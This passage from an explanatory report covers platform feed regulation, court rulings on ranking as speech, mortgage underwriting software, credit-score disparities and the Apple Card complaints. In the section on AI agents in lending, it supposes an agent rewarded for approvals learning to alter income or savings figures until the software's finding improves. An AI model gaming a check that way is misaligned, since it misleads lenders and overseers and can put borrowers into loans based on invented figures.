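| TikTok, February: addictive design | Harm from infinite scroll, autoplay and similar features; minors' use at night; how often people open the app | Screen-time tools that are easy to dismiss; parental controls that take time and skill | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks, adapt the ranking |
| Meta, July: addictive design | Harm from the same features; minors' use at night; how reels and stories could lead to excessive use | Similar time tools and parental controls; safety tips on a separate page | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make the ranking less engagement-oriented |
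| TikTok, November: rabbit holes | How the ranking leads users into long runs of similar videos | Dispersion, refreshing the feed, the "not interested" button | Stop using viewing time, rely more on stated preferences, improve controls, test regularly |

In both addictive-design cases, the Commission argues that a constant supply of new content puts users into "autopilot mode", but it asks for a different ranking only in general terms. The November findings specify which signal TikTok should drop. Officials told Martin that, to their knowledge, this was the world's first enforcement action against a major platform's engagement-based ranking.

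TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) described the legal basis of the case against Meta as contestable. The Act covers serious harm to physical and mental well-being, so the Commission has good grounds for treating compulsive use as a risk. It may have more trouble requiring particular remedies, because Article 35 lets a platform choose its own measures if they are effective. Meta could argue that better screen-time breaks would be enough without turning off infinite scroll.

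The first two fines under the Act were far smaller than the roughly $12 billion Meta could face. The Commission fined X first, and then fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*.

TikTok's competitors may face the same demands. The Commission is separately investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram, and in September 2026 it proposed a KIDS Act that would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired that provision. Unlike a decision against TikTok, the act would apply to the whole industry.

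### Whether ranking is speech

An American state that restricts feeds must comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government. California's SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds", meaning personalised feeds based on their past behaviour, unless a parent consents. It also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day, and from 2027 platforms must assess whether a user is a minor. Google, Meta and TikTok asked a federal court to block the law, and Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026.

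The companies relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts. The majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling on whether either law was valid. In a footnote, the majority said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that simply shows users what it predicts they will like.

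Davila put personalised feeds in that second group. Stanciuc (2026), in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*, quotes his view that such a feed is "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. He reasoned that a platform recommends cat videos because it predicts that the user will watch them, not because its managers think cats are good. But he accepted that moderation such as a ban on self-harm content can be expressive, because it involves a moral judgement.

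If ranking is not speech, California needs only a sensible reason to regulate it. Otherwise, the state has to meet a much stricter test, and a court may ask why parental controls or a narrower law would not be enough.

The platforms' best reply is that their feeds combine predictions about users with the company's own judgements. Facebook's managers decided in 2018 that comments mattered more than likes, and its ranking halved the scores of posts the company considered harmful. Each post's score therefore reflected both a prediction about the user and the company's view of the post. TikTok's dispersion counteracts recommendations based on a user's viewing time. These feeds do not respond "solely" to user behaviour, so the *Moody* footnote may not cover them.

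California can answer that its law does not restrict a platform's judgement about content, because the platform can still ban or demote whatever it likes in a minor's feed, as long as it does not use the minor's past behaviour to pick the rest. This answer is persuasive against a company that applies the same standards to everyone. It is weaker against one that could show its personalisation expresses a view of what is good for each user, but none of the companies' published formulas looks much like that.

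However, "mirror" describes feeds poorly. In the invented dieting example, the share of dieting videos rises from 5 to 63 per cent while the user's interest stays the same. The 2023 experiment on X found that turning on the ranked feed changed some political opinions, and an audit of the same platform found that users did not prefer the political tweets its ranking chose for them. None of this makes the ranking speech, because a machine can distort someone's interests without expressing anything. Davila's legal conclusion could therefore hold without his metaphor.

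A platform that wins in California by arguing that ranking is its own expression may find it harder to use Section 230 when a family sues over what its feed recommended. That section of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from many lawsuits over what other people post. In August 2024 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on *Moody* in *Anderson v. TikTok* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them.

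Davila ruled only that the companies were unlikely to win, which is not a final judgment on the law. The dispute then went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In September 2025, that court had already rejected most of an earlier challenge by NetChoice, the platforms' trade group, reasoning that whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works. The companies may therefore have to disclose more about their ranking if they want courts to protect it.

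### Meta pays and keeps its ranking

The day after Davila's ruling, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court decided the state's lawsuit against Meta. In March, a jury had imposed $375 million in penalties, $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations of consumer protection law. The judge had to decide whether Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, a legal category for harm to a whole community, and what Meta should do about it.

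In the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Biedscheid found that problematic social media use was one cause of a youth mental health crisis in New Mexico, though he accepted that many other things, including family and poverty, affect young people's mental health. He also found that Meta had designed features to maximise engagement. An internal Meta presentation from 2022 reported that 18.3 per cent of teenagers on Instagram showed behaviour associated with problematic use in a given week.

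He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a five-year fund to repair the harm. PPC Land's *Meta faces 567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* reports that he refused the state's request for a redesign of the recommendation algorithms. Paragraph 173 of the order, quoted in rawveg's *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (2026), grants "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms".

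Meta must therefore pay and change other features for minors in New Mexico, but it need not change how it ranks posts. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in the Associated Press article *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the order limits under-18s to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day, and hides like counts by default. Meta must also stop recommending children's accounts to adults who are not connected to them. This last measure addresses a failure of the recommender. According to an internal Meta document from 2019, 26 per cent of the accounts it recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers.

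Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or content recommendations because other platforms use them, and restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was disappointed because she considers these features very important in problematic use. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics said that evidence against any single feature will be weaker than evidence against the combination, which makes it hard for a court to single out the ranking for change.

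The payment equals roughly one day of Meta's 2025 revenue, so it alone gives the company little reason to change its ranking. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, has said that similar judgments in all fifty states would cost Meta $150 billion, which would give it more reason to do so. Meta said it would appeal, and the order set no deadline for the new safeguards.

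## Mortgage underwriting software in the United States

American mortgage lenders must approve or decline every application themselves, whereas TikTok could never have a person decide whether to show each video to each viewer. Underwriting software only makes a recommendation, but a lender that goes against a negative one takes on more paperwork and financial risk, so in practice the recommendation often determines the decision.

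Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac don't lend to home buyers but buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee payments to the investors who end up funding the loans. Lenders use a program from each company, Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter (DU) or Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor (LPA), to check whether a loan meets the company's standards. Lenders put most of their loans through DU, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025).

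### What the software assesses

A lender enters the application into DU and orders a credit report. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-03, Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists the information DU uses from each. From the credit report, DU uses late payments, the age of accounts, the share of available credit in use, bankruptcies, foreclosures and recent applications for credit. From the application, it uses the borrower's down payment, savings, debts and income, along with the type of property and loan.

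Some of these factors may surprise borrowers. DU rates someone with no active instalment loan as a higher risk than someone who is steadily paying off a car loan. A payment that was 30 days late last month counts against a borrower more than one from several years ago. Applying to several mortgage lenders around the same time does no extra harm, because DU treats it as shopping for a good rate. DU also ignores medical debts in collection.

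The effect of each factor also depends on the others. A high debt-to-income ratio (the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments) hurts an application most when the file contains other serious risks. A large down payment or substantial savings can offset a weakness elsewhere. DU therefore differs from the simple logistic model in the first section, where a late payment always lowered the score by the same number of points. Fannie Mae publishes the direction of each factor's effect but not its weight, so an applicant cannot work out her own result.

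DU does not use race or sex, though permitted factors such as savings can still put some groups at a disadvantage.

Both programs can also use bank records to help people with short credit histories. DU can count rent if a borrower has paid at least $300 a month for at least 12 months and meets certain other conditions. It can also assess how money moves in and out of the borrower's account. In LPA, positive cash flow "can only positively impact the credit risk assessment", according to Freddie Mac's *Loan Product Advisor FAQ*. But a tenant who pays in cash may get no benefit, because there may be no record of the payments.

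### The findings a lender can receive

DU checks whether the credit risk is acceptable and, separately, whether the loan meets Fannie Mae's eligibility rules. A reliable borrower's loan can fail the second check because Fannie Mae doesn't currently buy that type of loan.

| Program and finding | Meaning | What the lender can do |
|---|---|---|
| DU: Approve/Eligible | Acceptable risk, and the loan meets the rules | Sell the loan after meeting all conditions |
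| DU: Approve/Ineligible | Acceptable risk, but the loan fails a rule or falls outside what Fannie Mae wants to buy | Change the loan and resubmit it, or sometimes underwrite it manually |
| DU: Refer with Caution | Too much risk for a DU loan | Correct or add information and resubmit, or sometimes underwrite it manually |
| DU: Out of Scope | DU cannot assess this product, mortgage or borrower | Underwrite it manually |
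| LPA: Accept | Acceptable risk | Sell the loan if it meets the other requirements |
| LPA: Caution | Too much risk for an Accept | Improve the application and resubmit, or underwrite it manually |

An Approve/Ineligible finding is sometimes easy to fix. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-06, Approve/Ineligible Recommendations* (2023) gives the examples of documenting more income, which lowers the debt-to-income ratio, and making a larger down payment.

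The lender, not DU, makes the loan decision. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021) requires the lender to assess the application and "render a decision to either approve or decline" it. The lender must also check that DU's data were accurate and look for damaging facts that DU did not have. For instance, if a credit report shows a foreclosure that the software missed, the lender must determine whether the loan still complies with the rules.

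### One application and three submissions

Suppose a first-time buyer named Dana wants to buy a $300,000 house with $15,000 down. She earns $6,500 a month. The mortgage, taxes and insurance would cost $2,400 a month, and she pays another $500 on a car and credit cards. Her debt-to-income ratio would be 2,900 / 6,500, or 44.6 per cent. After closing she would have $4,800 in savings, enough for two months of housing costs. Her credit history is only two years long, and she uses much of her card limit.

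Suppose a lender submits an application from Dana, a hypothetical borrower, to Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter (DU) and gets a Refer with Caution. The findings are also hypothetical, since nobody outside Fannie Mae can calculate them. Under Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023), the lender should then check the income, assets and debts, look for relevant information that DU did not have, review the credit report for mistakes, and ask whether unusual circumstances explain any serious credit problems.

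An employee discovers that the application left out $700 a month in regular overtime. Adding it lowers Dana's ratio to 40.3 per cent, but DU still refers the loan. The employee then orders a report on Dana's bank account, which shows 12 months of rent payments.

| Submission (invented) | What changed | Debt-to-income ratio | DU finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Original application | 44.6% | Refer with Caution |
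| Second | Added overtime | 40.3% | Refer with Caution |
| Third | Added a year of rent payments | 40.3% | Approve/Eligible |

Dana got a different recommendation without anyone overruling the software, because an employee knew what information to add and took the trouble to find it. A busier employee might have stopped after the first submission, and Dana might never have learned that her rent could count.

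LPA gives lenders more specific advice. If a loan comes close to an Accept, a message called LPA Choice can show how much more income, savings or down payment might change the result. A worked example in Freddie Mac's *Tips for Reviewing Caution Mortgages* (2024) suggests an additional down payment of $25,100. Dana couldn't afford that, but in the same example the lender could instead submit bank records showing positive cash flow. Freddie Mac warns that neither step guarantees an Accept.

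This resembles the software that Citron and Pasquale wanted for consumers, but LPA sends the message to the lender, and Freddie Mac lets the loan originator decide whether to act on it. Since September 2025, the lender's report has listed the reasons for a Caution and possible ways forward in separate sections (Freddie Mac, *Loan Product Advisor Feedback Certificate v6.0 Summary and FAQs*, 2025). A refused applicant has her own legal right to reasons, which the Apple Card case tests.

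### When a person underwrites the loan

If Dana's third submission had also failed, the lender could have considered manual underwriting, in which an employee assesses the file under a separate set of rules. This is full human review, but the employee has less freedom than the word "manual" suggests.

Freddie Mac sets out these limits in *Underwriting Reminders for Loan Product Advisor Caution Risk Class Mortgages* (2023). If housing costs exceed 28 per cent of the borrower's income, or total debt payments exceed 36 per cent, the lender must explain its decision in writing. Total debt payments may not exceed 45 per cent. Even with her overtime counted as income, Dana's ratios are 33.3 and 40.3 per cent, so her underwriter would have to justify exceeding both guidelines.

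The underwriter also cannot rely on strengths that LPA has already counted. Freddie Mac's examples of new evidence are verified income missing from the original submission and the expected savings from an energy-efficient home. Without this rule, an underwriter could count the same savings account a second time. The rule also means that an underwriter who thinks LPA gave too little weight to Dana's savings can't approve her for that reason.

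For serious credit problems, Freddie Mac distinguishes between "extenuating circumstances" and "financial mismanagement". An extenuating event must have been isolated, beyond the borrower's control, and the reason she could not pay. Someone other than the borrower must document it. Without that evidence, the lender must conclude that she mismanaged her money. After a foreclosure, she then generally has to wait 84 months instead of 36. An underwriter might believe a borrower's account of an illness or a lost job and still have to classify the credit problem as mismanagement because the borrower has no paperwork.

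Freddie Mac encourages lenders to improve and resubmit applications that receive a Caution recommendation, and its 2024 guide says that a Caution "is not rejection". Its 2023 reminders describe a Caution as a strong indication that the risks are excessive and that the loan is unlikely to meet Freddie Mac's requirements. Both can be true, because the lender's most promising option is often to get a new recommendation rather than ask a person to depart from the old one.

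Manual review is still useful when a credit report contains a mistake. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* tells underwriters to have the credit data corrected and resubmit the loan to Desktop Underwriter. If there isn't enough time before the purchase, the lender may underwrite the loan manually. An employee can then disregard a debt that belongs to someone else, even if the credit bureau hasn't fixed its records yet.

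### Why lenders follow the recommendation

When a lender sells a mortgage, it promises that the loan meets the buyer's rules. These promises are called representations and warranties. If Fannie Mae later finds that the lender broke one, it can require the lender to buy the loan back, possibly after the borrower has stopped paying.

An Approve/Eligible finding makes the lender eligible for a limited waiver of some of these promises, according to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-05, Approve/Eligible Recommendations* (2015). A lender that receives a Refer with Caution finding isn't eligible for it. The waiver reduces the risk that Fannie Mae will later dispute the lender's judgment of the borrower, but it doesn't protect a lender that submits false information. Freddie Mac similarly offers relief from warranties about creditworthiness for qualifying Accept loans.

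The risk of having to buy a loan back can easily outweigh the profit on it. Suppose a lender earns $4,000 from making and selling a mortgage but would lose $80,000 if it had to buy the loan back. A 5 per cent chance of a buyback would cancel out the expected profit. The lender could therefore have a good business reason to refuse Dana even if it believes she will probably repay.

Approved loans can also need less checking. Freddie Mac's software can verify a borrower's income, job and assets from outside data, and can sometimes allow a sale without a traditional appraisal. It does not offer these services for Caution loans. In November 2025, Fannie Mae gave lenders some protection if an approved borrower has undisclosed debts other than mortgages. The applications the software rates lowest therefore get the most human review, while a straightforward one can go through with very little.

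Lenders have more freedom to refuse. An Approve/Eligible finding does not oblige a lender to make the loan, and many lenders add stricter rules, known as overlays. Fannie Mae's waiver protects a lender that approves Dana on DU's recommendation, but it does not help her if the lender turns her down anyway. Researchers need to see both the software's recommendation and the final decision to determine whether lenders treat people fairly at this point.

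### The end of the 620 minimum

Until November 2025, a borrower applying alone through Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter (DU) needed a credit score of at least 620. For joint applicants, Fannie Mae took each person's middle score from the three credit bureaus and averaged those middle scores. Someone with a middle score of 590 could therefore meet the minimum by applying with a partner whose middle score was 660, since their average was 625.

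Fannie Mae dropped its minimum credit score requirement for new Desktop Underwriter (DU) applications from 16 November 2025. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) explains that DU would instead apply a minimum standard based on its own evaluation of the credit report. WTOP reports that Freddie Mac had made a similar change earlier that year.

Bill Pulte, the federal housing director, called Fannie Mae's removal of the 620 minimum credit score for Desktop Underwriter (DU) loans a "big deal for consumers" but a "small or nothing deal for underwriting", according to Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. The change helps many consumers only if DU approves many applicants with scores below 620, and in that case the old minimum was an important part of underwriting. Approval rates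 for applicants just below 620, before and after the change, would show which description is more accurate.

The new rule probably fits individual circumstances better, because a single number leaves out much of the information DU can use from a full credit report, but it is harder for borrowers to understand. Someone with a score of 612 used to know that she needed eight more points. Now she has to apply to find out whether DU will approve her, and she may not learn how close she came.

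The change applies only to loans that go through DU. In its 2023 reminders, Freddie Mac still requires a minimum score for manually underwritten mortgages. A borrower with an unusual history could pass an automated assessment that has no minimum score, or fail it and then have to meet a minimum when a person reviews her file. Fannie Mae noted in its *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) that lenders must still meet federal rules on whether borrowers can afford their loans.

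### A choice of credit scores

For decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted scores from only one model, now known as Classic FICO. In 2022 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, approved two newer models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. The agency considers both more accurate, partly because they can use rent payments (*Credit Scores*, 2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | FHFA approves both new models and plans to require scores from each of them on every loan |
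| July 2025 | FHFA decides to let lenders choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 |
| April 2026 | A limited group of lenders starts using VantageScore 4.0 |
| 9 September 2026 | All approved lenders can use it |
| 30 September 2026 | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac align their fees for the two models |
| 24 November 2026 | FHFA publishes a plan for FICO 10T, with full adoption in September 2028 |

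Lenders took up the new option quickly. Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* reports that 37 per cent of the applications for conventional mortgages (those without government insurance or a government guarantee) created in DU in September included a VantageScore. Rodriguez (2026), in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*, reports that VantageScore's share of securitized mortgages rose from 5 per cent in September to more than 20 per cent in October, by the company's own figures. The two shares measure different things, since some applications never become loans and the rest take time to reach investors.

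The choice of credit score may now affect a borrower's price more than it affects DU's assessment of her risk, because DU evaluates the credit report itself. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge upfront fees that depend partly on the score, and lenders can pass these on through a higher interest rate. Since the same price grid applies to both scoring models, a borrower with a Classic FICO score of 678 and a VantageScore of 702 could get a cheaper loan if her lender uses the VantageScore. United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, has reported differences in pricing and eligibility between the two models.

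Lenders must use one model for everyone on a given loan but can choose again for the next loan. This creates a statistical problem, because the higher of two imperfect scores is more likely to be too high. If the models are equally accurate and their errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, picking the higher score overstates creditworthiness on average by

σ × √((1 − ρ) / π)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors. With an invented standard deviation of 20 points and unrelated errors, the overstatement would be about 11 points. The two models draw on the same credit files, so their errors probably overlap. With a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement would fall to about 6 points. That is small for most borrowers but could move someone near a boundary into a cheaper category.

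FHFA's original plan to require both new scores would have avoided much of this problem. The agency now says it and the two companies will take steps to limit the risk as appropriate. Competition could still help borrowers if it lowers the price of scores or leads lenders to consider people whom Classic FICO underrates. VantageScore estimates that full adoption would save nearly $1 billion in the first year, though the company has an obvious interest in that estimate. Rodriguez notes that a different score won't improve terms for every applicant.

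### Denial gaps with and without credit scores

The most widely cited evidence of racial gaps in mortgage approval comes from *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms*, a 2021 investigation by Martinez and Kirchner for the news organisation The Markup. They analysed more than two million applications for conventional home-purchase loans in 2019, using data that lenders must report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. They compared applicants while holding 17 factors constant, including income, debt and the size of the loan relative to the property's value.

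Lenders were 80 per cent more likely to refuse Black applicants than similar White applicants. The figure was 70 per cent for Native American applicants, 50 per cent for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 40 per cent for Latino applicants.

Industry groups objected that the analysis left out credit scores, which the federal government withholds from the public data to protect borrowers' privacy. The objection is serious because differences in scores can produce a racial gap in refusals even when lenders treat everyone with the same score alike. Suppose, for example, that lenders refuse 20 per cent of applicants with low scores and 4 per cent of those with high scores, whatever their race. If 20 per cent of White applicants and 45 per cent of Black applicants have low scores, lenders will refuse 7.2 per cent of White applicants and 11.2 per cent of Black applicants, making Black applicants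 56 per cent more likely to be refused.

Public data also omit the recommendations from DU and LPA. The Markup could therefore measure the outcome of the whole process but not tell whether a gap arose in the software's assessment or the lender's decision. It blamed algorithms in its headline, but these data could not show that they were responsible.

For *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2022) used the confidential version of the data, which included credit scores and the software's recommendations. They found that minority applicants had significantly lower credit scores on average, borrowed more relative to their property's value, and were less likely to get an automated approval. These and other visible risk factors explained most of the difference in refusal rates, leaving a gap of about 1 to 2 percentage points.

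The economists then used the software to test whether discrimination caused the remaining gap. DU and LPA don't receive an applicant's race, but they use more of her file than the economists had. If two groups look equally risky in the economists' data but the software approves one less often, the groups must differ in some risk factor missing from that data. The economists found such differences and concluded that they explained at least part of the remaining gap, so unequal treatment by lenders seemed to play a smaller role than earlier research had suggested.

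The two sets of results are closer than they look. If lenders refuse 5 per cent of White applicants, an 80 per cent higher rate for Black applicants would be 9 per cent, a gap of 4 percentage points. Accounting for credit scores and the software's findings could plausibly reduce that gap to 1 or 2 points, which would still be one or two additional refusals for every 100 Black applicants.

The second study is better evidence about whether lenders treat similar files differently. It cannot establish that the software's recommendations are fair, because it treats them as legitimate information about risk. If DU underestimates the creditworthiness of some groups, controlling for its recommendation would hide part of the harm. It would also hide differences in the help that applicants receive. If loan officers had searched harder for overlooked income when the applicant was White, more White applicants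 would end up with an approval from DU, and comparing people with the same final recommendation would miss the reason. Neither study can count people whom a loan officer discouraged from applying.

### What approved borrowers pay

A lender can approve two equally risky borrowers and still charge one of them more. Researchers usually find it difficult to tell whether a higher rate reflects discrimination or a risk they cannot see. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) got around this problem by studying loans for which Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac takes on the risk of default and charges fees based mainly on the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. If two borrowers fall in the same bracket on both measures, differences in their credit risk should not affect what the lender charges.

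Even so, Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk. The researchers estimated the extra cost at more than $450 million a year across these loans and those insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which serve many borrowers with small down payments.

On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gaps were similar at online and traditional lenders, although online lenders had smaller gaps on some FHA loans. An earlier version of the paper reported a gap of 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) on home-purchase loans and found that online lenders discriminated about 40 per cent less. On Dana's $285,000 mortgage, 7.9 basis points would cost about $225 in the first year.

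Software can produce such gaps without using race as an input if it sets higher prices for people who are less likely to compare offers or who live where lenders face little competition. These higher prices don't reflect the lender's risk, and neither DU nor LPA sets them.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as the price. Borrowers can pay "points", an upfront fee, in return for a lower interest rate. *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (Bhutta and Hizmo, 2021) found that differences in points offset the differences in interest rates on FHA loans. Minority and White borrowers faced the same menu of rates and points but tended to choose different combinations. This weakens any claim based on interest rates alone, though it doesn't directly contradict the results for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans.

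### More flexible models and better data

Lenders might hope to reduce these gaps with more accurate predictions. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used US mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013 to compare a traditional logistic model with machine learning, which can find more complicated combinations of risk factors. They checked which borrowers each method would treat as safer.

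Machine learning predicted default better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit from it. In a simulated credit market, it widened the differences in interest rates both between groups and within them. The main reason was the model's greater flexibility, rather than its ability to infer race from other information. That flexibility let it distinguish more sharply between safe and risky borrowers, and more of the borrowers it newly classed as risky came from disadvantaged groups.

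This is a simulation of what lenders would do with the predictions, so it doesn't show that any real lender has widened the gap. But it is good evidence that a more accurate model may not help everyone.

In *How Costly Is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied credit data on about 50 million consumers and found that scores predicted default less accurately for minority and low-income groups. The main cause was a lack of information in their credit files, which were often "thin", with few accounts or a short history. Adding group membership to the model would not have fixed this.

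Less accurate scores can exclude good borrowers even if they are not biased in either direction. For example, a lender might require at least a 92 per cent chance of repayment in a group of 1,000 people, half of whom have a 98 per cent chance of repaying and half an 82 per cent chance. If the score labels 500 people "safe" but some of them are from the 82 per cent half, some people from the 98 per cent half are not labelled "safe".

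| Share of people the score labels correctly (invented) | Average chance that someone labelled "safe" repays | Reliable borrowers approved, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 500 |
| 75% | 94% | 375 |
| 60% | 91.6% | 0 |

In the last row, the lender approves nobody, because even the people labelled "safe" fall just short of its requirement. The group is exactly as reliable as before, but the lender is now too unsure which people in it are reliable.

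Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise for all groups would cut disparities in mortgage approval by about half. This estimate depends on their model of how lenders behave, but it suggests that rent and bank records could do more for people like Dana than a more complicated analysis of the same credit file. It is also the best argument for the newer scoring models, if the bureaus receive the rent data those models can use. Martinez and Kirchner had criticised Classic FICO for ignoring on-time rent.

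The studies reach different conclusions largely because they examine different parts of the process.

| Study | Question | Main comparison | Part of the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez and Kirchner | Who gets refused? | Similar applicants, without credit scores | Software and lender together |
| Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo | Do lenders refuse similar applicants equally often? | Applicants with similar scores and software recommendations | Mainly the lender's decision |
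| Bartlett and colleagues | Who pays more? | Borrowers in the same cell of the price grid | The lender's pricing |
| Fuster and colleagues | Who gains from machine learning? | Two models using the same loans | The prediction, in a simulation |
| Blattner and Nelson | Are scores equally accurate? | Scores and later defaults across groups | The score and the data behind it |

A lender could therefore show no racial bias in following DU's recommendations and still charge Black borrowers higher rates and rely on scores that are less accurate for them. Finding no bias at one step doesn't rule it out in the rest of the process. The case of the student lender Earnest concerns the separate question of whether an unequal result also breaks the law.

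### AI agents and the responsible person

Much of the work around DU and LPA is collecting documents, comparing them and calling people, which clearly suits AI agents. In 2025, United Wholesale Mortgage introduced Mia, an AI assistant that calls borrowers for mortgage brokers. Fannie Mae offers Ask Poli, an AI search tool for questions about its lending rules. An agent could also spot the missing overtime, request the bank report and resubmit the application, as Dana's loan officer did. If it did this for every applicant, people would depend less on finding a diligent employee.

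Simple mistakes in such work can get past a human check. Homebuyer.com's *Freddie Mac Guidelines*, an explanation of LPA written by the site's AI research agent, Mortgatron, repeatedly describes LPA as Fannie Mae's system. It also sends readers to the wrong company's guide for the official rule. Freddie Mac's original text appears lower on the same page, and the site says its editorial team reviews every article. A home buyer would probably lose only a little time, but a lender's agent that confused the two sets of rules could misjudge whether a loan qualifies for sale.

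An agent rewarded for approvals could also learn to keep changing the income or savings figures until the finding improves, because LPA Choice messages show a lender what might turn a Caution into an Accept. A legitimate correction and a fraudulent change, such as adding $700 of invented overtime, both appear as resubmissions. DU prints the submission date and time on each report, so a lender that keeps the earlier reports can check whether new evidence supported each change.

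Federal law still holds the lender responsible for the decision. Under the ability-to-repay rule, a mortgage lender must make a reasonable, good-faith determination, based on verified information, that the borrower can afford the loan. Fannie Mae states that Desktop Underwriter (DU) does not check whether loans comply with federal and state laws and that lenders bear "sole responsibility" for compliance. A lender cannot transfer that duty to Fannie Mae by following DU's recommendation, nor could it transfer the duty to an AI agent.

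Under the SAFE Act of 2008, people who take mortgage applications and offer or negotiate loan terms for pay generally need a licence or federal registration. The law requires background checks, and state-licensed loan originators must also pass a test. Software that only collects payslips is unlikely to raise a licensing problem, but a software agent that discusses rates with a borrower and proposes a loan comes much closer to the work that the law reserves for licensed or registered people.

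Under these laws, it is clearer who is responsible for a loan than who has to review the application. The ability-to-repay rule requires the lender to consider and verify particular facts, but it doesn't require an employee to read every file. A lender could have software gather the evidence and DU assess it, then approve the loan under a policy its managers wrote months earlier. Dana could hold the company responsible, and her paperwork would name a licensed loan officer, even if no one, including that officer, had independently judged whether she should get the loan.

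## The Apple Card complaints: explaining a refusal and contesting it

A mortgage applicant usually has a loan officer who can look for missing information and resubmit her file, but people who wanted an Apple Card in 2019 applied through an app. Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the credit card that August and promised that iPhone users could apply for it and start using it "in minutes". Apple advertised the card as "created by Apple, not a bank", though Goldman Sachs set the credit policy, made the lending decisions and ran customer service. Three months later, customers accused the bank of giving women lower credit limits than men, and one customer said the bank's staff could not explain why.

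### Spouses with different limits

On 7 November 2019, the tech entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson began tweeting about the Apple Card. His credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where most of what either spouse earns belongs to both. A customer service agent could not explain the algorithm or the difference in limits. His wife could not yet ask for a higher limit because new cardholders had to wait six months.

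Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, replied that he had received ten times his wife's limit even though they had no separate accounts or assets. PaymentsJournal quotes his complaint that it was "hard to get to a human for a correction".

Within days, Goldman Sachs reviewed both couples' files and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped the six-month wait for everyone. So human review changed the outcome, but only after two well-known men had complained in public, and a customer without a public following would probably have had to wait.

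### What New York's regulator found

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) draws on several thousand pages of company records, interviews with people who complained, and underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the card's launch to the first complaints.

The department looked for both deliberate discrimination, known as disparate treatment, and disparate impact. It used regression, a statistical method that compares people while holding other factors constant, and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination of either kind. A federal rule that took effect in July 2026 removed disparate impact from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's regulations, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

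The department also asked Goldman Sachs to explain its decision on each person who had complained. The bank named the factors in every case, such as debts, income, missed payments or the share of available credit in use. All of the factors were lawful, and the decisions appeared to follow the bank's policy.

Many complainants assumed that spouses who share finances are entitled to the same credit terms. But a lender scores each person's own credit history, and the department found that these histories often differed. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. Other card companies often let a customer add a spouse as an authorised user, who can spend on the account without a credit check. The Apple Card didn't, so each spouse had to apply and be scored separately.

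This is good evidence that Goldman Sachs did not judge women more harshly than men with similar files. The department published no estimates or margins of error, but with so many applicants it should have noticed a large gap. The comparison cannot show whether the files themselves put women at a disadvantage. If couples tend to put the mortgage in the husband's name, wives will have thinner credit histories and lower limits. A regression that compares them with men who have equally thin histories will not detect this disadvantage. The department also wrote that lawful credit scoring can still perpetuate past discrimination.

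### What the bank changed

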